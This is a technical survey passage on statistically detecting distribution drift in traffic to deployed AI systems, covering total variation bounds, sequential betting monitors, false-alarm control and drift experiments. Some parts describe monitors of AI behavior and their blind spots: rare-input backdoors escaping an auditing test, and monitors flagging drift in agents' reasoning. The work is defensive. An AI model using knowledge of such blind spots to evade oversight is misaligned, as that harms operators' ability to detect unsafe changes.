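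Distinguishing zero drift from a fixed amount of drift takes fewer inputs than estimating the amount. In *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) show that the test needs, up to a constant factor, the larger of K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and K^(1/2)/ε² inputs, where ε is the drift to be detected, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in shares (twice the TV). For a fixed ε and many categories, the first term is larger. With a million categories, K^(2/3) is 10,000, while K/ln K, the corresponding term for estimation, is about 72,000.

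*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes the hard cases behind this limit, in which the two distributions agree on all the frequent categories and differ only on the rare ones. With too few inputs, hardly any rare category appears more than once, so the main evidence about drift is how often the same rare category appears in both samples. Repeats of the frequent categories carry no information about drift and obscure this evidence. A safety monitor may well face this pattern, since most traffic can stay the same while a few unusual kinds of request replace others.

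### Testing against a tolerance

An operator seldom needs to know whether drift is exactly zero, because real traffic always changes a little. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, repeat an old warning that, given enough data and a flexible enough classifier, a test for equality will reject equality however small the difference is. A busy service that used such a test to decide when to re-estimate risk would do so constantly.

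Tolerant testing replaces the test for equality with two thresholds on TV, a < b. With high probability, the test must return "below" if TV is at most a and "above" if TV is at least b. Either answer is acceptable in between. This suits a trigger for re-estimation because the operator can set a to cover ordinary fluctuations and b to the largest drift the margin allows.

The tolerance is expensive. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give the number of inputs needed when both distributions are unknown. Writing ε₁ = 2a and ε₂ = 2b, their algorithm uses on the order of

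max( K^(1/2)/ε₂², K^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3) ) + K × max( ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)² )

inputs from each distribution. The first part is the cost of testing for zero drift, and the second part is the price of tolerance. Canonne and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the second part by more than a factor of about ln K. The table applies the formula with b = 0.10. Because the formula omits constant factors, only the comparison between columns and rows is meaningful.

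| Categories | Telling zero TV from 0.10 | Telling TV below 0.05 from TV above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 66,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 86,000 | 6,300,000 |

A test can tolerate a very small amount of drift without needing more inputs. When P is known exactly and there are 10,000 categories, for example, a test for a TV of 0.10 can ignore drift of up to about 0.005. The operator does not have to choose the tolerance in advance, because the algorithm automatically achieves nearly the best tolerance that the sample size allows.

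As the tolerance a grows, the problem becomes one of estimating the distance. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, point out that any estimate of the distance gives a tolerant test, which reports "above" when the estimate is well over a. For large tolerances, no other test does much better. They also find that the chi-square test performs poorly when some deviation is allowed. In a simplified model with normally distributed measurements, the chi-square statistic and the sum of absolute values are equally good at detecting departures from exact equality, but a test using the sum of absolute values can allow larger harmless deviations without losing power.

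### No assumption-free upper bound for continuous data

All of these sample sizes grow with the number of categories. Continuous data, such as sensor readings or the numerical vectors that represent texts, have infinitely many possible values. Hore and Barber prove that in this case samples give no useful upper bound on total variation without further assumptions.

Suppose a method calculates an upper bound on TV from two samples, and the bound is correct at least 95% of the time whatever P and Q are. If no single value has positive probability under both P and Q, as is true of all continuous distributions, then by the theorem the method must return 1, the largest possible TV, at least 95% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even in one dimension and even if P and Q are identical. A method that ignored the data and returned 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise would do equally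 well.

The proof replaces P with a distribution that is far from Q but whose samples look like P's. Let P′ be the distribution that picks an entry at random from a fixed list of a billion values drawn from P. The list has probability zero under Q, so the TV between P′ and Q is 1. The method must therefore return 1 at least 95% of the time when given samples from P′ and Q.

A sample of 1,000 values from P′ has the same distribution as a sample of 1,000 from P, unless the sample from P′ includes some list entry twice. The chance of that is at most 1,000 × 999 / (2 × 1,000,000,000), or about 0.05%. So on samples from P and Q, the method must return 1 at least 94.95% of the time. A longer list makes the chance of a repeat as small as one likes, so the method must return 1 at least 95% of the time.

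Jiao and colleagues cite an older result that, for any estimator and any sample size, there are continuous distributions for which the average error in the estimated TV is almost 0.5, no better than always guessing 0.5. That result concerns specially chosen distributions, but Hore and Barber's theorem on upper bounds covers every pair of continuous distributions. An operator who wants an upper bound therefore cannot hope that real traffic will be an easier case.

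Text is not strictly continuous, since a few short prompts, such as greetings, recur often, but the same argument applies to the traffic that does not recur. Suppose 80% of requests are long prompts, each so improbable that it will practically never appear again. We can replace that 80% with draws from a huge fixed list and leave the rest unchanged. A method that is valid for every P and Q must then return an upper bound of about 0.8 or more at least 95% of the time. So for unrestricted text, a sample of deployment traffic cannot supply the limit on TV that the basic risk bound requires.

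Total variation (TV) is hard for an operator to estimate because it can observe so little about users. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the TV between the outputs of two language models, or of identical weights run on two software engines. Language models build text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an auditor can choose the beginning of a text and query a model about the next token. The number of queries needed grows only with the square of the text's length and the number of possible next tokens, not with the number of possible texts. An operator cannot query the population of users in this way.

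### Lower bounds from events and classifiers

Proving that drift is large is much easier, because TV is at least as large as the change in the probability of any single event. In the running example, the share of computer security requests rises from 0.05 to 0.15. If the operator observes these shares in two samples of 1,000 each, the difference is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.013. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% lower bound on TV of about 0.078. This bound does not depend on the number of other categories or the variety of texts within them.

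The operator has to choose the event before looking at the data. Among many categories, some will change noticeably by chance, and picking the one that changed most would give a bound that is too high. The operator can check several events by dividing the 5% chance of error among them.

A classifier can find a suitable event automatically. Suppose one mixes equal numbers of inputs from P and Q and trains a classifier to guess where each came from. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the fact that the best possible classifier has an error rate of ½ − ½ TV. Any other classifier does worse, so for every classifier

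TV ≥ 1 − 2 × (error rate).

A true error rate of 45% therefore means that TV is at least 0.10. An error rate of 50% gives no useful lower bound, because a better classifier might have succeeded. Tao and colleagues suggest that P and Q can be considered similar if no classifier gives a large lower bound. This is valid if "no classifier" covers every possible classifier, but an operator can try only some of them on a finite sample. Hore and Barber's theorem shows that failing to find a large lower bound in this way cannot give a general guarantee that P and Q are similar.

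### Detecting a 1% change

Michel and Näf turn classifier scores into a lower bound that accounts for sampling error. The operator splits the data and trains a classifier on one part, so that its score ρ(z) estimates the probability that an input z came from Q. The operator then scores the remaining inputs, chooses a cutoff t and computes the share of inputs from each sample that score above t. The lower bound is the share for Q minus the share for P, minus 1.645 standard errors of that difference, or zero if the result is negative.

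The bound is valid because "scores above t" is an event like any other. A poor classifier lowers the bound but does not invalidate it. The split is necessary because a classifier can memorize its training inputs and appear to separate them even when there is no drift.

Most classifiers use a cutoff of 0.5, which gives the lowest overall error. Michel and Näf use a simulation to show that this cutoff can be a bad choice for detecting drift. P is a 12-dimensional normal distribution centered at zero. Q is the same except that 1% of its inputs come from a second cluster, centered three standard deviations away in each of the first two dimensions. The true TV is about 0.0097, just under 1% because the two clusters overlap slightly. Michel and Näf trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and tested it with 10,000 inputs from each distribution.

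| Cutoff | Inputs from P above it | Inputs from Q above it | Difference in share (Q − P) | 95% lower bound if fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,879 | 4,850 | −0.0029 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 75 | 0.0062 | 0.0047 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, nearly half of all inputs score above the cutoff, and the difference in shares has a standard error of 0.0071, almost as large as the entire drift. Michel and Näf also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "P" and "Q" many times and counts how often the shuffled data show at least as large a difference. The p-value was 0.65, so the test did not detect the drift.

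At a cutoff of 0.7, very few ordinary inputs remain, and most of those above the cutoff come from Q. The shares are 0.0013 and 0.0075, and the standard error is

√( (0.0013 × 0.9987 + 0.0075 × 0.9925) / 10,000 ) = 0.00094.

The bound is 0.0062 − 1.645 × 0.00094 = 0.0047, about half the true drift. The permutation test gave p = 0.0009. (A split of 13 to 75 is far less likely than that under pure chance, but a permutation test cannot return a p-value much below one divided by the number of shuffles.)

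The calculation assumes that the difference in shares is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with only 13 inputs on one side. Michel and Näf construct a case in which a fixed-cutoff bound fails because only a handful of inputs fall on one side of the cutoff. A more careful operator could compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each share at 97.5% confidence and subtract one from the other, which gives a lower bound of about 0.0037.

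An operator who tries several cutoffs and reports the best result loses the guarantee. Michel and Näf's adaptive bound avoids this by considering all the cutoffs together. The method ranks the inputs by score and counts how many of the lowest-scoring ones come from P. If there were no drift, these counts would be distributed like draws without replacement from an urn, so one can calculate how far they are likely to stray from their expected values at any point in the ranking. The method then finds the smallest TV consistent with the observed counts. In the simulation, the adaptive bound was 0.0022, while their bound with the cutoff of 0.5 was zero.

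If the margin is 0.005, neither 0.0047 nor 0.0022 is large enough to prove that the drift has exceeded it, although the true drift is almost twice the margin. An operator who waits for that proof before re-estimating risk would not yet act. More data would help, but repeated checks need their own correction for false alarms.

Small drift is easiest to detect when the new inputs resemble nothing in P. If they are perfectly distinguishable from the old ones, a suitable cutoff can reveal drift that affects only slightly more than one input in N, where N is the total sample size. If the drift only makes common inputs slightly more or less frequent, it must affect on the order of one input in √N to be detectable. With a million inputs, these limits are roughly one in a million and one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors. A good classifier can therefore help most with novel inputs, for which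 the old safety tests provide the least evidence.

### Measuring less, or assuming more

Samples can prove that drift is large, but they cannot prove that it is small without an assumption or a less demanding definition of drift. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke made an early case for changing the definition in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (2004). They called total variation (TV) "overly sensitive" and gave the example of two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. If one distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other is the same except that it never produces such numbers, the TV is 0.10, although few users of the data would care about the difference.

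They proposed measuring the largest change in probability over a limited family of events that the user cares about, such as all rectangles on a map. If the family is simple enough, the required sample size does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For example, if an operator lists 50 events in advance and draws 1,000 inputs from each distribution, all 50 measured changes are within 0.087 of the true changes, with 95% confidence. For a million events, the margin is only 0.13. The full TV over 100 categories covers 2^100 events, so it needs much more data.

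A small distance over such a family limits the rise in risk only if the set of harmful inputs is one of the family's events. In that case, the basic risk bound holds with this distance in place of TV. But an operator who could list the harmful inputs would probably have blocked them already.

Hore and Barber's **blurred TV** keeps all events but reduces the resolution. They add the same kind of random noise to the inputs from P and Q, then compute the TV between the resulting distributions. The size of the noise is called the bandwidth. For example, two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centered at 1 and −1, have a TV of 0.68. With normally distributed noise, their blurred TV is 0.52 at bandwidth 1 and 0.25 at bandwidth 3. The blurred TV is never larger than the ordinary TV. It approaches the ordinary TV as the bandwidth shrinks and zero as the bandwidth grows.

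Blurring makes an upper bound possible because it turns a sample of isolated points into a smooth distribution, and two such distributions can overlap. The upper bound is the blurred TV between the samples plus the same allowance as before, 0.055 for samples of 1,000. It is valid for any P and Q, but it limits the change in risk only for a hypothetical system that receives the noisy inputs. The real system's risk could change more if harm depends on input differences smaller than the noise.

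The method also works poorly in high dimensions, where sampled points lie so far apart that moderate noise does not make them overlap. Hore and Barber study distributions spread fairly evenly over a ball of radius 1. When the number of dimensions is much larger than ln n, where n is the sample size, the upper bound stays near 1 unless the bandwidth is at least on the order of 1/√(ln n). Noise with a bandwidth far above 1 makes any two distributions on the ball look alike. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, while ln n is about 14 for a million inputs.

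Embeddings may still be usable if they lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, because the blurred TV then depends mainly on the dimension of that subspace. In a simulation with 20 dimensions and 200 inputs per sample, the blurred TV clearly separated different amounts of drift when nearly all the variation lay along one dimension, but the curves for drift and no drift nearly coincided when the variation spread over all 20. To choose the bandwidth, Hore and Barber suggest pooling the two samples and splitting the pool at random into halves, so that there is no drift between them, then taking the smallest bandwidth at which the upper bound for the halves falls below the tolerance. This requires either a bound that holds for all bandwidths at once or separate data for the final measurement.

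Another option is to assume that P and Q belong to a known family of distributions. Tao and colleagues assume that both are normal, or belong to the wider exponential family, and show that a suitable classifier then estimates total variation with an error that shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The estimate is most accurate when the distributions are far apart. Tao and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that researchers commonly treat image and text embeddings as normally distributed. But a new type of attack might form a small separate cluster, in which case the assumption would be false and the guarantee would no longer apply.

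Andersson and Molén (2026), in *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models*, derive an upper bound on the total variation (TV) between two distributions built from a fixed list of component densities. ("Drifting models" here are image or data generators trained by moving their outputs toward a target. The term does not refer to drift after release.) The method measures a difference between the two distributions at a limited number of points, then calculates the largest mismatch in the components that could have produced those measurements. The bound increases if the chosen points respond only weakly to some mismatch, because a small measurement could then hide a large difference. When the measurements cannot rule out an undetected mismatch, the method abstains and returns a TV of 1.

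The distributions may also lie slightly outside the family, provided the user supplies a valid limit on how far outside. Andersson and Molén say that this limit must come from external evidence. Such evidence would be hard to obtain for user traffic, because setting the limit means claiming that one unknown distribution is close to another.

If the operator sorts inputs into fixed categories, the finite-sample results apply again. But the operator then has to assume that the harm rate in each category stays the same, because changes within a category can't be detected from the category counts.

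For text, a common way to make finer categories is to group embeddings. *MAUVE* (2021) does this to compare machine-written text with human writing. As *SOL* (2026) describes the procedure, a language model converts each text into a vector, traditionally the model's internal representation at the last token. The k-means algorithm then groups the vectors from both samples into clusters of nearby points, and the share of a sample's vectors in each cluster gives that sample's histogram. MAUVE compares the two histograms with a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but an operator could compute their TV instead.

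Embedding makes texts with similar vectors hard to tell apart, and clustering then treats all texts in a cluster as identical. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that such clusters retain information about syntax and coherence but ignore surface-level features. They suggest that this may be an advantage when judging the quality of generated text, but it could be a weakness in a safety monitor because some attacks depend on an exact string of characters or an unusual spelling.

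A drift monitor should also fix its clusters before the current traffic arrives, for example by clustering a separate set of reference inputs. MAUVE clusters both samples together, so its categories depend on the data being compared, and the confidence bounds for fixed categories do not directly apply. Fixed clusters also keep the results comparable from week to week.

Estimating TV over many clusters requires a lot of data. With 500 equally common clusters and 10,000 inputs per sample, two samples from the same distribution would have an apparent TV of about 0.13. Reducing that to 0.005 would take more than six million inputs per sample.

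## Testing a stream repeatedly without false alarms

The confidence bounds in the previous section hold for a single comparison of two samples. A deployed system receives new inputs continually. An operator who wants to catch drift early will repeat the comparison every day or hour, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How false alarms accumulate

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If an operator runs one every day for 30 days on fresh, independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test, repeated without end, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is stable.

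Some monitors repeat the test after every observation, using a rolling window of recent data. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated this approach on a language model that grades other models' answers. The grader re-scored one human-labeled example for every five items in a stream of 1,200, and a rolling test at the 5% significance level checked whether the gap between its scores and the human labels had changed. On streams where nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another.

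The simplest correction divides the 5% among the tests. With 30 daily tests, each one gets about 0.17%, which raises the threshold from 1.6 to 2.9 standard errors. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given drift on a given day, the operator needs 2.3 times as many inputs per day. An operator with no end date can allot 0.05/(t(t + 1)) to day t, because these amounts add up to 5% over all time. By day 365, however, the same chance of detection requires 5.4 times as many inputs per day as an uncorrected test. Tests that use only one day's data also cannot combine weak evidence that recurs every day.

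### Betting against "no drift"

Sequential tests based on e-values accumulate evidence and let the operator check it at any time. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis (here, that there has been no drift). It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If there is no drift, the probability of a payout of $20 or more is at most 5%, because otherwise the expected payout would exceed one dollar.

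A test supermartingale is the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and keeps placing such bets. Without drift, the expected wealth after the next bet, given everything observed so far, is at most the current wealth. By Ville's inequality, the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. For example, if the bettor quits on reaching 20, the expected final wealth is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test is therefore anytime-valid, meaning that an operator can check the wealth after every request and raise an alarm at 20, with a total false alarm probability of at most 5% however long the monitor runs.

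In the running example, 5% of requests under P were about computer security. Suppose the operator knows this share exactly and wants to detect an increase. After each request, the monitor multiplies the wealth by

1 + 2 × (X − 0.05),

where X is 1 for a security request and 0 for any other. The factor is 2.9 for a security request and 0.9 otherwise. Under P its average is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the first request is about writing, the wealth falls to 0.90. A security request then raises it to 2.61, and a programming request lowers it to 2.35.

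If the share of security requests has risen to 15%, the wealth typically grows by about 7% per request and reaches 20 after about 43 requests. Without drift, it typically shrinks by about 5% per request.

The operator can ignore small increases by replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.055, which keeps the average factor at or below 1 for any share up to 5.5%. Betting in the other direction can certify that an event is rare. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* gives an example that tests the hypothesis that a robot's prediction errors exceed a limit at least 10% of the time. Each error within the limit multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and each error above it multiplies the wealth by 0.55, so 62 errors in a row within the limit are enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

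### Betting on a classifier's guesses

Operators seldom know in advance which kind of request will become more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, have a classifier look for the difference. In each round:

1. A fair coin determines whether the next input comes from the reference sample or from current traffic.
2. The classifier gives the input a score from −1 (certainly current) to 1 (certainly reference).
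3. The monitor reveals the origin. The payoff is the score if the input came from the reference sample, and minus the score if it came from current traffic.
4. The monitor multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × payoff, where λ is the fraction of wealth staked.
5. The classifier trains on the input and its origin.

With λ = 0.5 and a score of −0.6, the wealth grows by 30% if the input is current and shrinks by 30% if it is a reference input. If P and Q are identical, the input contains no information about the coin, so the wealth is multiplied by 1 on average for any classifier. Training has to come after the bet, because a classifier already trained on the answer could increase the wealth without any drift.

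In the running example, TV is 0.10, so the best possible classifier identifies an input's origin correctly 55% of the time. If every bet is the same size, the wealth takes about 600 inputs to reach 20. If the classifier uses the true shares and bets in proportion to its confidence, reaching 20 takes only about 190 inputs, because the bets are large on security requests and small on the rest. A classifier that has to learn the difference will need more inputs.

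With a small change to the test, an alarm becomes evidence that drift exceeds the margin. Let the payoff be 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. If TV is at most 0.005, no classifier can average more than 0.005 per round, so if the operator subtracts 0.005 from every payoff, the expected payoff is still at most zero. Reaching 20 is then evidence that TV exceeds 0.005. But if the true TV is 0.01, even the best classifier needs about 240,000 inputs to reach 20. As with the classifier bounds in the previous section, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that drift is small.

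### False alarms and detection delay

A long quiet period makes a simple betting test slow to detect drift. After 1,000 requests without drift, the wealth in the security example is typically around e^(−47). If the security share then rises to 15%, the monitor needs about 710 requests to reach 20, compared with 43 if the rise happens at the start.

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, avoids this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. In the test's classical form, the factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) notes that this form is weak because the operator must know both distributions.

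Because the monitor keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies. The operator can instead control the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that raising an alarm when the wealth reaches c guarantees an average run length of at least c.

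A service that receives a million requests a day and can accept one false alarm a month would set the threshold at 30 million. When the security share rises to 15%, the wealth grows from 1 to 30 million in about 245 requests. Reducing false alarms to one a year adds only about 35 requests to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

The size of the drift matters much more. If the security share rises only from 5% to 5.5%, even the best bet takes about 67,000 requests to detect the change, or a little over an hour and a half of traffic. The bet designed for a rise to 15% tends to lose money at 5.5%, so it may miss this drift for a very long time.

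Zhou and colleagues address this by relearning the bet as data arrive. Their adaptive monitor estimates when a change might have begun, trains a classifier to separate inputs before and after that point, and bets on the next input. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and soon generated one about ambiance. A fixed monitor was slow even though the researchers had built it from example texts about ambiance. In clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, the adaptive monitors also detected a known model update faster than the fixed ones.

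Methods with similar false alarm rates can differ greatly in what they detect. Li compared a betting test with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, after calibrating Page–Hinkley on 60 drift-free streams. Both kept false alarms below 10%. When a slightly more lenient version replaced the grading model, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, while Page–Hinkley detected it in 8% and 40%. Betting tests are not always faster, though. Farran's anytime-valid monitor had a competitive detection rate but took much longer when only part of the input space had changed. In *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020), a moving-window test detected gradual drift sooner on average than a sequential test, which never raised a false alarm.

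### Choosing the reference and the live window

A monitor that compares each period only with the one before can miss slow drift, as the monthly example in the first section showed, and sampling noise makes this worse. Suppose the share of security requests starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the operator samples 5,000 requests each week. The weekly change is only about a quarter of a standard error, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects it only about 8% of the time. After 26 weeks, the share has reached 7.6%, and a comparison with a fixed sample of 5,000 inputs from P shows a difference of more than five standard errors.

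Comparing inputs with last week's still helps show when a sudden change happened. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. For a safety estimate, though, replacing the baseline without measuring risk again would hide the drift.

The length of the live window involves a similar compromise. If 10% of traffic changes overnight, a seven-day window shows a change of only 1.4% after the first day. A one-day window shows the full 10% but contains a seventh of the requests, so its sampling noise is about 2.6 times as large. Ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends may also look like drift in a one-day window. CUSUM doesn't need a fixed window length, because it effectively tests every possible start date for the change and uses the one with the most evidence.

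### Mismatched samples and dependent inputs

Calibrating on samples of the wrong size can also cause many false alarms. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated monitors for AI agents that turn each agent's written reasoning into a vector. Each monitor compares the average of 500 reference vectors with the average of the latest 100. A common way to set the threshold is to split the reference sample into two halves of 250 many times and take the distance between the halves' averages that only 5% of the splits exceed. With this threshold, the monitor flagged unchanged agents in the highest risk tier about 90% of the time.

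The small live window caused the false alarms. The squared distance between two averages is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the sample sizes. This sum is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the actual comparison, which is 50% larger. Because the vectors had 128 dimensions, the distance varied little from sample to sample, so nearly every unchanged agent exceeded the threshold.

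Narayanan and Nagaraj correct this by repeatedly drawing a sample of 500 and a sample of 100 from the reference data, with replacement, and setting the threshold from the distances between the two samples. With this threshold, the monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. The vectors were synthetic and the drift was large, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect real drift. The corrected threshold still allows a 5% false alarm rate in each window, so false alarms still accumulate over repeated windows. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle these by sending small exceedances to a human reviewer and suspending an agent only if the exceedance is large or persists.

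Reusing one reference sample causes a different error. Suppose a reference sample of 1,000 inputs happens to contain 43 security requests, although the true share under P is 5%, an ordinary sampling error of about one standard deviation. A monitor that bets against a share of 4.3% then has a small advantage on every request, and with a well-chosen stake its wealth reaches 20 after about 5,000 requests, even with no drift. A service with a million requests a day would receive that many in under ten minutes. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) warns that multiplying individually valid e-values does not always give a valid sequential test, and its method accounts for the dependence that a fixed sample creates.

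In this example, the operator could bet against an upper confidence bound on the share, about 5.5%, which adds a small chance of error. Zhou and colleagues reuse a fixed sample, but their proof that false alarms stay controlled holds only in the limit of a large sample. They also require that the classifier never train on that sample. In their experiments, 30 reference examples were enough, but running a monitor for millions of requests gives a sampling error more time to cause a false alarm.

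The guarantees also fail when inputs depend on each other. If one user asks five security questions in a row, the wealth in the betting example is multiplied by 2.9^5, or about 205, and the monitor raises an alarm. If requests were independent, the chance that a given five in a row all concerned security would be about three in ten million. But a user who has just asked one security question may have an 80% chance of asking another. The average factor for the next request is then 0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 2.5, so the bet is no longer fair.

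One remedy is to treat each user as a single observation and bet on the share of that user's requests that concern security. The reference share must then also be an average over users. Heavy users get no more weight than anyone else, so a change among a few of them can alter the risk per request without triggering the monitor. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest resampling whole blocks of consecutive data when setting thresholds, but leave this to future work.

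### Auditing behavior on the same prompts

An operator can apply a betting test to a model's responses as well as to its inputs. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to an original model and a possibly changed one. A scoring function rates each response, for example for toxicity, and a small neural network learns to distinguish the two sets of scores. Because both models receive the same prompts, the test detects changes in the model and is unaffected by changes in what users ask.

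The auditor chooses a tolerance, ε, for how much behavior may change. Let φ be the network's output for a score. After each prompt, the test multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(original score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.

If the average difference between the outputs is at most ε, the average numerator is at most 1 + ε. This is no more than e^ε, so dividing by e^ε makes the bet fair or unfavorable. The tolerance slows detection. With ε = 0.0038, the division alone reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts.

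The tolerance ε limits the "neural net distance", the largest difference in average output between the two score distributions for any network in the chosen class. Each output must lie between −½ and ½, so this distance never exceeds the total variation (TV) distance between the distributions and can be much smaller. An auditor therefore cannot use a TV margin directly as ε.

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them. For Llama 3, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least changed versions within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples. They then set ε to 0.0038, the estimated effect of changing only the sampling settings. With 4,000 samples, the test detected increased toxicity in all five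 versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. When they compared translations with those from a much better model, about 100 samples were enough to detect the difference in nearly every run.

These sample sizes are small enough for routine checks after a model update, but they apply to changes that affect many responses. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to find backdoors, which change behavior only on rare inputs.

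### Ignoring shifts the system can handle

A test for any drift raises alarms even when the new inputs are easier or safer than the old ones. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid such alarms using conformal p-values. For each new example, the method measures the error between the model's prediction and the true label. The p-value is the share of calibration examples with an error at least as large. Without drift, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor can bet on small p-values by multiplying its wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5), so a p-value of 0.02 increases the wealth by 48%.

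WATCH also runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. When this monitor detects a shift, WATCH starts giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current traffic. If the distribution of labels given inputs has not changed and the weights are accurate, the weighted p-values are again uniformly distributed and the main monitor should not raise an alarm. Alarms from both monitors suggest an input shift too extreme for reweighting to correct, while an alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the distribution of labels given inputs has changed.

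In an experiment with medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced an input shift that made the prediction sets more reliable. The standard conformal test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. In an experiment with brightened photographs, WATCH did not raise an alarm for mild changes, but it did when the brightening was strongest and only 30% of the images were unaltered.

WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 observations on average to detect harmful conditional shifts in three datasets. An anytime-valid test that directly tracked how often prediction sets missed the true label needed 537, 603 and 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when Prinster and colleagues instead controlled the average run length. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the direct method needed 111, 154 and 193.

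The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition from the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value was valid but two were dependent. The corrected theorem allows a shift to depend on which examples came earlier but not on their order, and the covariate-shift setting in the experiments satisfies this condition. In practice, WATCH stops adding to its calibration set once reweighting begins, so the dependence from reusing a fixed sample can return. WATCH also requires the true label for every example, which an operator monitoring a chatbot for harm rarely has at the time of the request.

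## Experiments on whether input drift predicts worse behavior

A valid alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the system has become more dangerous. That depends on which inputs changed. Operators still monitor inputs because outcomes are often known only later. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the same reason, but adds that input drift correlates only weakly with performance loss. Researchers have studied the connection by deliberately changing the inputs, then checking whether a detector flags the change and whether the system behaves worse.

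### Altered images and radio signals

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared drift detectors on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered the test sets by adding noise to the images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and by removing images of one class. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Most detectors reduced each image to a short list of numbers, then tested at the 5% level whether those numbers had the same distribution in the altered and original images.

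The best detector used the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. It tested each class's probability separately and corrected for the number of tests. Over all the simulated shifts, it detected 47% with 100 altered-set images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones, as in the methods of the previous sections, detected 21%, 51% and 67%. The averages hide large differences between shifts, as these detection rates for the best detector show:

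| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and enlargement | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Images of one class only, some also altered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When only 10% of the images had changed, the detection rate with 1,000 images was 54%, compared with 84% when all of them had.

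Some of the shifts that the detectors found were harmless. For COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs from one half of the rotation as the reference and those from the other half as the new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a harmless shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, where the sixes are drawn slightly differently. But when Rabanser and colleagues rotated, moved and enlarged the digits by a medium amount, accuracy fell further as they altered more of the images.

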